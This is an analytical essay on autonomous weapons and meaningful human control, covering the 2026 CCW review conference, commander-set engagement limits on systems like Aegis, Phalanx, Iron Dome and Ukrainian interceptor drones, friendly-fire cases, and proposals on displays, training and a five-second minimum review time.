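Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has been drafting a "rolling text". In the 2025 versions, the group proposed that states maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons so that their use complies with the law of war.

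The draft connects such control with limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and the scale of the operation. It also calls for training and measures against automation bias, so it goes further than requiring a person to be present.

The draft sets no minimum time for a decision. Limiting how long or over what area a weapon operates would not give a ship's crew more time, but it would reduce the number of civilian aircraft the weapon could reach by mistake. The duty to reduce automation bias would be hardest to meet in a saturation attack, when operators have the least time to question how the system has labelled a target. A government could formally comply by adding a training course, so the draft's effect would depend on whether anyone tested the operators afterwards.

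### Where the states disagree

The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 128 member states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. Because the convention works by consensus, opposition from a few states, including the United States and Russia, blocked the treaty mandate.

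The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. One argument for voluntary norms is that governments can revise them as the technology changes, while an overly broad treaty could forbid automatic defences that save a ship's crew. But a state under pressure can also abandon voluntary norms.

Russia argued that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The duties to verify targets and cancel mistaken attacks do apply to people who use autonomous weapons. But those rules don't specify how much time and information a supervisor needs, and states now differ most in practice on this question.

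Most participating governments said the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A treaty could turn vague duties into common limits, and would give governments firmer grounds to object when another state broke them. But it would bind only the states that joined, and those most likely to use such weapons on a large scale might stay out.

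The Red Cross also wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, and said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Under its 2021 position, a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would be restricted to certain targets, places, periods and situations. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under these restrictions, so protecting crews from saturation attacks does not by itself require rejecting a treaty.

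Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Both assessments are reasonable, since the group now has a mandate to draft an instrument but any state can still block it in 2028.

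## Can people exercise control by setting limits before an attack begins?

Militaries deal with short decision windows mainly by having commanders decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where and when. The weapon then fires within those limits without further human approval. The Red Cross wants limits of this kind in a treaty. They can give people real control, because people make the decision while they still have time to think, but the quality of that control depends on how well they foresee what will fly into the area.

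Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an accountable person must make an informed decision before anyone uses force. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, wants officials to stop talking about humans "in the loop" because the phrase implies continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles don't have after launch. CNA (2018), a study by an American military research organisation, similarly concludes that human control works best when it extends over the whole targeting process. Deveraux (2026), a US Army War College monograph, offers the Pentagon a framework for deciding when, where and how to use autonomous weapons.

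### What a commander can set

On American warships, "doctrine" also refers to rules in the computer. Each rule has the computer label a track hostile, or fire at it, if the track's speed, height and heading fall within certain ranges. One ship can enter an identification rule for a whole networked group, which keeps the labels consistent but also spreads any mistake in the rule to every ship.

The table gives illustrative examples of the main settings.

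| Setting | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Missiles but not aircraft | Firing at a crewed jet |
| Speed and altitude | Faster than 200 m/s and below 300 m | Firing at a helicopter or a cruising airliner |
| Zone | Within 10 km of the ship | Firing at traffic further away |
| Safe corridor | A lane for returning aircraft | Firing at friendly jets |
| Hours of operation | Ten minutes after a missile warning | Leaving the weapon on automatic after the attack |
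| Permission level | Only tracks identified as hostile | Firing at something unknown |

NATO forces use three standard permission levels for air defence. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The choice between "free" and "tight" therefore determines whether crews may fire at something they have not identified. In 2024, the USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets that appeared on its screens as "unknown". A machine set to "weapons free" could also have fired at them, but one set to "weapons tight" would not have unless another rule had labelled them hostile.

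### Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Brookings' *In the Loop* lists four modes for the Aegis system on American warships.

| Mode | What people do | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Judge, with the system's help, when and at what to shoot | Supports that judgement |
| Automatic special | Set priorities, such as bombers before fighters | Decides how to carry them out |
| Automatic | Receive the data | Works without them |
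| Casualty | No part in the engagement | Does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit |

In the automatic special mode, officers still make a tactical choice, but only once for the whole attack. In the casualty mode, the last human decision may be to switch the mode on. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), the US Navy's own account, describes operators choosing the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception, which resembles the semi-automatic mode.

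The Phalanx gun has two main modes. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the system performs all of these steps itself. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls the gun and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says the gun automatically engages anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft, so even its original task included aircraft that might have a pilot.

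Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, combines limits set in advance with operator approval. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes a digital map that shows protected areas, places where a rocket can land safely, and airspace where crews must take extra care for aircraft. The software predicts where each rocket will land and marks in red those heading for a protected area. Within seconds it compares more than 800 ways to intercept each one, leaving out those that would violate a no-fire zone. It then recommends a launch option for the operator to approve, and the operator can instead choose another or override the system.

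One Iron Dome battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. The people who draw the protected areas therefore decide which places within that area will go undefended. They can take days and consult anyone they choose, while the operator who later approves a launch has only seconds.

### A rule for anything fast, low and inbound

Suppose a ship's commander enters a rule to fire at any track that is faster than 200 m/s, lower than 300 m, less than 10 km away and on course to pass within 1 km of the ship. The numbers are illustrative, not any navy's settings. The table assumes that every track is heading for the ship.

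| Track | Speed | Altitude | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 5 m | Fires |
| Friendly jet returning to a carrier | 220 m/s | 250 m | Fires |
| Helicopter | 70 m/s | 100 m | Holds fire |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | 100 m | Holds fire |
| Airliner landing at a coastal airport | 75 m/s | 250 m | Holds fire |
| Airliner at cruising height | 230 m/s | 10,000 m | Holds fire |
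| Missile diving at 45 degrees | 900 m/s | Above 300 m until the last half-second | Fires too late |

A machine following this rule would not have fired at Iran Air 655. When the USS Vincennes launched its missiles, the airliner was flying at about 195 m/s and at an altitude of about 3,900 m, which the ship's radar had measured correctly. The machine would be more likely to shoot down the friendly jet, because the jet fits the rule just as a missile does.

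The rule also misses slow drones and diving missiles. If the commander widens it to include anything faster than 100 m/s and lower than 3,000 m, it will cover most jet-powered drones and allow some time to respond to a diving missile. But it will also cover an airliner climbing through 2,000 m at 125 m/s from a coastal airport if its route passes over the ship.

To protect the friendly jet, the commander could mark a corridor 2 km wide and switch the rule off inside it for anything above an altitude of 150 m. A jet at 250 m would be safe there, while the system would still fire on a sea-skimming missile. But a pilot who turned 30 degrees off the centre line at 220 m/s would leave the corridor in about nine seconds, and a pilot with damaged instruments might not notice. An enemy who learned of the corridor could also send a missile along it at an altitude of 200 m. For airliners, the commander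 could exempt the civilian airways, but an attacker could use an airway as cover, so Admiral Crowe's worry about the Vincennes case applies here too.

A time limit reduces the number of aircraft that the rule can endanger. If one friendly jet an hour crosses the zone and takes a minute and a half, a rule that is always on exposes 24 jets a day. If the commander switches it on for ten minutes at a time, only about one activation in five will coincide with a crossing. That assumes jets arrive at random times, but they often return just as the enemy retaliates for their strikes, as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. The limit can also run out during an attack, and somebody then has to decide whether the weapon should go back to requiring human approval or keep firing without it.

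### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has moved quickly towards automated defence because mass drone attacks leave it short of both time and pilots. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that mobile gun crews used to have about a minute to react to a drone, but faster Russian models can cut that to six seconds. Tripling a drone's speed can cause this tenfold loss because aiming still takes the same time. For example, a crew that spots a drone just over 4 km away and needs 21 seconds to aim has a minute to spare if the drone flies at 50 m/s, but only six seconds if it flies at 150 m/s.

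Ukraine's main new defence against Russian drones is the interceptor drone, a small aircraft that chases and destroys them. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, puts a year's production at 100,000 and the success rate of missions at more than 60 per cent. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, cites an air force statement that by the end of winter interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed. In May 2026 interceptors brought down more than 3,500 drones, according to the army chief's count in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

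Most of these interceptions still relied on a pilot's skill. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site relaying a New York Times report, says that by June the Ukrainian company SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, out of thousands of interceptions in all. SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions because it could not have staged enough practice flights.

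Manufacturers leave different parts of the job to the operator. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes the simplest kind of help, in which the pilot flies the interceptor most of the way.

| Interceptor | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| LITAVR | Highlights a target up to about 2 km away and flies to it | Confirms it by eye and presses "Intercept"; can still control thrust and detonate the drone |
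| SkyFall's P1-SUN | Spots and marks the target, then follows it | Flies close enough to see the shape, orders the drone to follow and orders the strike |
| MaXon's interceptor | Flies to the target, identifies it and attacks | Chooses a target from live tracks and orders the attack |
| SkyFall's system in testing | Launches when radar detects an attack | Would oversee several engagements at once |

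*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says a system automates 95 per cent of the interception. DroneXL identifies its maker as MaXon, a start-up. The ministry doesn't explain what the percentage measures, and the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target. If the figure measured time, an interception that once kept a pilot busy for ten minutes would need 30 seconds of attention, and one operator could handle 20 times as many interceptions.

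The earlier queueing example also assumed 30 seconds to identify one drone. Automating the flying therefore lets an operator spend almost all the available time on identification, which is a good use of it. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out that manual piloting strictly limits how many drones one person can stop in a mass attack. But once flying no longer takes up the operator's time, the identification check becomes the slowest step and the next candidate for automation.

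Automatic launch could give the operator more time to decide, as long as a person still orders the strike. An interceptor that takes three minutes to reach its target normally has to launch before the crew has finished deciding. If it launches automatically, the operator can use those three minutes to check the track and call the interceptor off if something looks wrong. A mistaken launch would waste a drone that costs about $1,000. Automating the attack as well would save the operator more work but remove that check. DroneXL notes that nobody has explained on the record what happens when hundreds of drones arrive faster than operators can authorise strikes on them.

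### When should a machine fire alone?

The argument for letting a machine fire without human approval applies when there is too little time for a useful human check. Requiring approval would then leave the ship undefended against an incoming missile, while a machine could respond in time but would sometimes hit the wrong target.

Let q be the chance that a track matching the rule really is a missile, s the chance that a shot stops it, H the harm the missile would do, and W the harm of shooting down whatever else it might be. Firing automatically does less harm than holding fire if:

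q·s·H > (1 − q)·W

Suppose the weapon stops 70 per cent of missiles, and a missile that gets through kills 37 people, the number who died in the attack on the USS Stark. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing does less harm once q exceeds 7 per cent. If the other possibility is an airliner carrying 290 people, q has to exceed 92 per cent. This calculation includes only deaths and weights them equally, though many people would give more weight to the deaths of civilians than to those of sailors who accepted the risk.

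The comparison explains the usual conditions for automatic fire. The target should be a munition, because nobody is inside it and few other objects share a missile's speed and flight path. The force should control the area, so that no airliners are in it and friendly pilots know the corridors. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working without loss of human responsibility. A lone ship in mid-ocean meets this condition much better than one in the Gulf.

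Commanders also need tests that show how the weapon behaves, because otherwise they are guessing at q and s. Tests can rule out frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. If a system holds fire in all of 300 trials with harmless aircraft, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, if 1,000 flights crossed the zone each week, the system would wrongly engage ten of them.

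Where these conditions hold, the argument is persuasive. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* goes further and argues that these weapons can make the use of force more ethical if they are designed responsibly and subject to suitable control measures. Horowitz writes that navies have used the Phalanx gun safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Its record is good but not perfect. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

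### Situations nobody foresaw

The main weakness of advance limits is that people write them for the situations they can imagine, as the Missouri's decoys show. Gross reported in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* that Iron Dome batteries launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets during a Hamas exercise in Gaza in March 2018. The radar had misidentified the bullets as rockets.

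Israel's air-defence commander, Zvika Haimovich, denied that either a person or the equipment had made an error. He told reporters that the army had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest near the border and that crews had "five seconds to decide", according to Zitun in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. The setting was defensible on cost grounds. An interceptor cost about $50,000, so firing at a track with a 1 per cent chance of being a rocket is worthwhile if the rocket would do more than $5 million of harm, counting lives. Haimovich added that in an emergency he would hold fire on some targets that he would intercept in quieter times. In a saturation attack, a crew that wastes an interceptor may need it a minute later.

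Limits can also fail because friendly forces don't follow them. In May 2021, an Iron Dome crew shot down an Israeli Sky Rider drone returning from Gaza. The Jewish Press (2021) reports that the crew had followed its protocols, but the drone's operator had not coordinated the flight with the air force or answered a query. Weather can also make a setting wrong. CIMSEC, an American naval forum, argues that crews in the Red Sea were surprised partly because they lacked environmental data that the Navy had long had the tools to provide.

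Newer AI may make this weakness worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that autonomy is most useful when communications fail and decisions must be fast. Those are also the conditions in which current AI models are most fragile, operators are most inclined to trust them, and no person is available to step in.

People also face unforeseen situations, and often handle them badly. The Vincennes crew had correct data and still fired. A machine can at least be consistent, and commanders can choose what it does when a track doesn't fit. They can have it hold fire and request permission, let it fire only twice before it needs new permission, or set the rule to expire. Better development would also help. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only during final testing, too late to change the basic design. Nicholas Fronzo, who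 directs Aegis work at a Navy laboratory, told Watermolen that the laboratory tests the system in stages and tells crews about any known defects.

That reply is partly right, but the people on watch on the Gettysburg did not know that their identification system was faulty. Attackers also look for gaps. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) therefore requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. But Paul Scharre, an analyst who annotated the text for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), notes that its standard is softer than that of the 2012 version. Tests and training no longer have to "ensure" that the weapon works as expected, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

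### A veto that takes too long

A supervisor's power to stop the machine is worth something only if:

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop the weapon < time until the shot is irreversible

Suppose a system warns its supervisor three seconds before it fires. A supervisor who needs two seconds to notice the warning, two to judge it and one to press the button will never prevent the first shot, however alert they are. A longer delay before firing would help, but it would leave less time to stop a real missile.

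One answer is to build weapons that people can still stop after launch. In May 2021, during fighting in Gaza, an Iron Dome missile headed for an Israeli F-15 after the system mistook the jet for a target. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the crew noticed the error and destroyed the missile seconds before impact. In the earlier worked example, the interceptor took eight seconds to fly 5 km. A crew that could destroy it in flight would have most of those eight seconds for a veto, without delaying the launch. This doesn't work for guns, because a crew can't stop a bullet after firing it.

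A veto that cannot arrive in time should not be counted as a safeguard. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that a force should slow the system or narrow its task until review is possible, or else admit that the decision is effectively autonomous. Responsibility would then fall more heavily on the developers, the testers and the commanders who set the limits, which would be clearer than blaming a supervisor who had three seconds to act.

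Bode and Watts would resist the idea that limits set before an attack are enough, because they regard control at the moment of use as decisive and don't think earlier controls can replace it. But those earlier limits are the only control over the first burst from a Phalanx. A supervisor is still worth keeping, because they can prevent a second mistake even when they can't prevent the first.

### From missiles to people

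Critics also fear that permission to fire automatically at missiles will spread to targets with people in or near them. According to the U.S. Navy, the current version of the Phalanx adds a camera-based sensor so that it can also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Boats and helicopters, unlike missiles, usually carry people. In 2023, American policy also extended the saturation exemption to the defence of uncrewed vessels.

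In Ukraine, the same companies work on both kinds of target. At the demonstration DroneXL describes, SkyFall's team walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers while a drone's targeting system located one of them and waited for a pilot's order. Developers there say the technology no longer requires human confirmation, and they describe keeping it as an ethical choice. Gun turrets may also come to search for people. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* (Casey, 2025), a scenario imagined by a US Army officer, a tank crew checks the automatic scan settings on its sights, which then search for soldiers on foot as well as vehicles.

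Defenders of fast automatic weapons reply that a commander need not let a weapon fire automatically at everything its sensor can detect. A crew can set a ship's Phalanx to fire automatically at missiles but require approval for boats, and the Navy's description doesn't show that crews do otherwise. Boats are also slow enough to leave time for a decision. Horowitz accepts that it would be much harder to show that an autonomous weapon could judge whether an individual is a lawful target than to show that it could recognise a ship or a plane.

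The reply works only if somebody maintains the distinction in practice, which is difficult in a mixed attack. When Kuwaiti defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, they were facing aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). A rule limited to munitions would have spared the F-15Es if the sensors had classified them correctly, but it would also have let Iranian aircraft through. A commander in that position has a strong reason to extend the rule to aircraft. Requiring separate permission for each type of target, and a senior officer's approval for anything crewed, would at least make that a deliberate choice.

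### False alarms and escalation

An automatic defence can also worsen a crisis if one side treats its reaction as proof of an attack. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that commanders who adopt AI too eagerly may use systems that can't grasp context, and so escalate a conflict unintentionally. The Iron Dome false alarm of 2018 came close to this. The interceptor launches set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions, although no rocket had been fired. Gross suggests that the army may have wrongly believed the machine-gun fire was aimed at Israel.

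Firing an unnecessary interceptor is much less provocative than launching an unnecessary air strike, particularly when the interceptor explodes over the defender's own territory. A working defence can also calm a crisis, since a government whose cities are unharmed is under less pressure to hit back. The risk of escalation is greater for a ship near a rival's coast, where an automated defence system might shoot down a patrol aircraft that was only observing. A commander there could require human approval before the system fires on crewed aircraft, and accept some extra risk to the ship.

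Retaliation doesn't need to be as fast as interception. In 2018, crews had five seconds to decide whether to launch interceptors, but according to Zitun, the first reports of the tank fire came about two hours after the alarm. By then the army had announced that nobody had launched missiles at Israel.

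## Can better displays, training, staffing or a minimum review time restore judgement?

When people still have to decide during an attack, better displays, training and staffing can help them use the available seconds well. A legal minimum review time could stop a force from shortening the decision further. The evidence is best for displays, because the US Navy began a research programme on them after the Vincennes shootdown. The best-known proposed minimum is five seconds, which rests mainly on experiments with drivers and with out-of-date maps.

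### What the Navy learned from the Vincennes

The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme began by studying the mistakes experienced officers made with their existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes simulated crises near a coast, with many aircraft that were hard to identify. Officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. Mistakes like these may explain why the Vincennes crew thought the airliner was diving.

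The officers relied heavily on recognition. When they assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw with something familiar, and 12 per cent working out a new explanation. Recognition is fast, but it goes wrong when an airliner resembles the expected attacker. The designers therefore tried to make each aircraft's behaviour easier to see, and left the decision to the officers.

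Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* describes the prototype's six panels. The upper three, meant for deciding quickly whether to shoot, showed the selected track's current data, a graph of its recent movements against the range of each side's weapons, and a chart of the earliest and latest times each response would work. The lower three, meant for slower analysis, showed the evidence for and against the computer's assessment, a comparison with typical threats, and a list of all tracks in order of priority.

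Eight expert teams then tested the prototype display in a simulator. Each ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams sent fewer messages to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype 66 per cent of the time.

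This is better evidence than most research on human oversight, because the participants were experts under time pressure and the researchers compared each team with itself. But there were only eight teams, and Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each panel contributed. None of the three results is a measure of attacks on harmless aircraft, so they don't show that the display would prevent another mistake like the Vincennes's.

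Officers disliked the panel that compared a track with typical threats and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. That version also had a small arrow showing whether a track's altitude was rising, steady or falling, which officers with conventional equipment had to infer. On the Vincennes, such an arrow could have shown at a glance that the shouted reports of a dive were wrong. But, as Admiral Crowe objected, a climbing aircraft might still be hostile.

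### Does anyone have time to read the reasons?

A display can show an officer only an instruction to fire, or it can show what is happening and why the computer recommends firing. Hutchins and colleagues prefer the second kind because an officer who sees only the instruction has to work out the reasons for it before trusting it. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

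The panel of evidence for and against was meant to stop officers from clinging to a first impression. It also listed the assumptions they would have to accept. To treat a track as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check, but that takes minutes. At four words a second, just reading a panel of ten eight-word lines takes 20 seconds, almost twice the 11-second window in the earlier example of a missile at 900 m/s.

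When time is this short, a display might show only the strongest piece of evidence against the label, such as "climbing" or "civilian code". Software would have to select that evidence, and could select it badly. An officer with a minute could read the whole panel, and an analyst reviewing a building could open the original images and reports.

A confidence score is quicker to read but less informative. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* opens with an imagined naval officer who sees a 94 per cent score that a vessel is an attack boat. She has time to read the number but not to find out what else the vessel might be, so she approves the strike. If the score is accurate, about six of every 100 such recommendations are wrong, but she can't tell from it whether this is one of them. With a note that the radio signal might come from a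 different vessel, she would at least know what to check.

The score may be wrong when conditions change. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's developers first trained it to recognise objects using images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until they added images from there. In unfamiliar surroundings, such software can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a warning that the terrain differs from the training images may be more useful than the score.

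Warning people about a display's flaws doesn't always help either. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had people guard a checkpoint in a computer simulation, shooting enemies and sparing friends. In their first experiment, 24 people shot fewer friends and more enemies when they had a handheld map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In the second, with another 24 people, the dots sometimes lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions. Participants then shot significantly more friends, and telling them about the lag made no measurable difference.

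The lag probably misled people because a friendly soldier could stand where the map showed nobody. The missing "friendly" labels on the Gettysburg's screens posed a similar problem. Every participant did the round without a warning first and may have formed habits there, so the experiment is not conclusive about warnings. But it suggests that a display should show the effect of old data directly, for example by drawing a circle around each dot to mark how far the soldier might have moved. In ten seconds, a walking soldier covers about 15 metres, while a jet flying at 220 m/s would need a circle with a radius of 2.2 km.

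### Training for saturation and for wrong labels

Training lets a crew do some of its thinking before the decision window opens. By 1999, TADMUS researchers had developed several kinds of training that together would have taken about 12½ hours. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, chose 5½ hours of it for their experiment. Computer lessons on decision-making took 2½ hours, a teamwork workshop took 30 minutes, and the rest was practice in a simulated control room.

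After each practice fight, an instructor replayed it and paused at the difficult moments. For example, the rules of engagement require a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before sending a warning, but in a narrow gulf the aircraft may be close enough to attack before it leaves. Inexperienced officers often handle this conflict badly. A crew that has discussed it during a replay doesn't have to work out an answer while the aircraft approaches.

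According to Johnston and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that the training and the display each improved performance under stress. They planned to test the two together by comparing eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Their 1999 paper describes the plan but gives no results. They also report that observers had found it hard to agree on how to score a team's decisions, which makes it harder to show that training improves judgement.

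A saturation drill in which nearly every track is hostile, say 19 missiles in every 20 tracks, can teach a crew that firing is usually right, even on weak evidence. Patriot crews in 2003 had trained for heavy missile attacks, but much of the traffic they met was friendly. Drills should therefore include airliners, returning jets and aircraft with broken transponders, as well as long quiet periods in which attention drifts. This requires simulator time and takes crews away from other duties.

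Crews also need practice with the weapon's settings. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on John Hawley's study of Patriot, describes how this safeguard failed in the second fatal shootdown. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status in preparation, and the system fired automatically. Hawley concluded that the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Practice might have prevented the mistake, but software that did not fire when ordered to get ready would have prevented it too.

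Real errors may be too rare for operators to learn from. If a system mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator handles 50 tracks a shift, a wrong label appears about once in 20 shifts, and the operator may never find out that it was wrong. An instructor can put five wrong labels into one training session and show what each looks like.

Training with too many machine errors could make operators suspicious of everything. Suppose that after such training an operator wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct labels. If one track in 1,000 is mislabelled, the operator would reject about ten correct labels for every real error. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the true error rate and teaching the signs of particular faults, such as a track labelled "missile" that flies too slowly to be one. The West Point cadets in the aircraft-recognition experiment paid attention to how thoroughly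 a machine had been tested, which suggests that people can use such information.

### More people and a better division of work

Adding reviewers shortens the queue, as adding a fourth operator did in the earlier example of sixty drones, but it doesn't give them more time to assess a single fast missile. Ships also have few spare bunks.

Splitting identification from firing decisions gives one person time to study tracks while another follows the wider fight. On the Vincennes, the officer who should have checked the airliner's altitude was also talking to headquarters by radio. But splitting the jobs can slow a crew down if they take different amounts of time. Suppose identifying a track takes 30 seconds and deciding whether to fire takes ten. Four people who each do both jobs can handle six tracks a minute. If two identify and two decide, the team can handle only four, because the people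 deciding have to wait for identifications. With three identifying and one deciding, the team can again handle six.

A split also creates more messages, and each message is a chance to pass on the wrong track number. A shared display can help, since the teams that tested the Navy's prototype needed fewer messages to clarify the situation.

A limit on the number of tracks or targets per person would stop a force from assigning operators more than they can attend to. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which people could follow up to five moving objects at once. Air-defence software records where the tracks are, so an operator can manage more than five, but probably not many more than five that need active attention. In the earlier example of slow drones, 108 tracks were in view at once, and a strict limit of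 five would have required 22 operators.

The effect of limiting how many targets each person reviews depends on where the time pressure comes from. Buildings can be reviewed the next day, but defenders facing more drones than they can review must ignore the excess or let a machine handle it. If each target needs a 30-minute review, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A headquarters with 20 reviewers would have to hire more people, spread the strikes over several days or openly break the rule.

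Second reviewers work best if they can see something the first reviewer could not. The table uses the earlier example, in which a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The first reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and rejects 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. Either reviewer can reject a target.

| | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct ones rejected | Total errors | Extra reviews |
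|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 9.5 | About 30 | None |
| A second reviewer for everything approved, with separate evidence, who catches 60% of the remaining errors | 8 | 19 | About 27 | About 960 |
| The same, but with the same screen, who catches 20% of them | 16 | 19 | About 35 | About 960 |
| A second reviewer for 100 doubtful cases that contain 15 of the remaining errors, who catches 60% of those | 11 | 10 | About 21 | 100 |

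In this example, a second look at the same screen increases total errors, though it may still be worthwhile if a wrongful attack is much worse than a missed target. Concentrating the second review on doubtful cases gives the best result for about a tenth of the work, but those cases must first be found, for instance by selecting targets with old images or sensors that disagree. Doubtful cases are also harder to judge. If the second reviewer wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct ones instead of 1 per cent, almost all of the gain would disappear.

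### Planning for human control before a weapon enters service

Before a crew receives a weapon, its designers have settled what the screen shows and how long the operator has to decide. Boardman and McNeish, drawing on a NATO research group's work, therefore advise planning for human involvement throughout a system's life. Their sample requirement for decision time becomes useful once a project fills in the numbers.

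A navy could require, for example, that three operators correctly identify 95 per cent of sixty mixed tracks in ten minutes. Designers could build the display to meet that requirement, and testers could check it with ordinary crews before the navy bought the system. The navy would need to repeat the test after a major software update, because a change that speeds up recommendations also shortens the time for each check. If the crews failed, the navy could add operators, improve the display or restrict where the system may operate.

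Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues for testing before the Pentagon awards a contract. It wants each system to come with a standard document that lists its training data, known failures, suitable uses and uncertified uses. This could stop a commander from taking software trained in one region to another without knowing the risk. But certification takes time, and a document written before purchase goes out of date as developers retrain the model.

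### The five-second proposal

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The aim is to make human approval the default, so that armed forces have to justify removing it. A five-second minimum alone would not achieve this, because a weapon that waited five seconds for a veto and then fired could comply.

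The proposed five-second minimum review would apply by default to non-time-critical attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons but would have to notify Congress. They could also require a longer review, for instance where many civilians are present. The proposal excludes defences that have to react immediately to incoming munitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by stopping rockets and guided missiles within milliseconds, and C-RAM, which defends bases.

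The exclusions match the distinction between imposed and chosen time pressure fairly well. A ship's gun could still fire at a missile without delay, but a drone searching for vehicles would have to wait.

### Where the number comes from

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases the five-second figure on two kinds of research. It concludes from studies of drivers taking over from self-driving cars that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that more time helps until about seven. It uses research on telling friend from enemy to set ten seconds as the point at which waiting starts to have real drawbacks. Five seconds falls between the three-second and ten-second limits.

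The main driving study gives a less definite answer. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips, lasting between one and 20 seconds, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. Participants then placed the cars on a map and said whether each was faster or slower than their own. The number of cars they placed stopped improving measurably at about seven seconds, and the accuracy of the positions stopped improving measurably at about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

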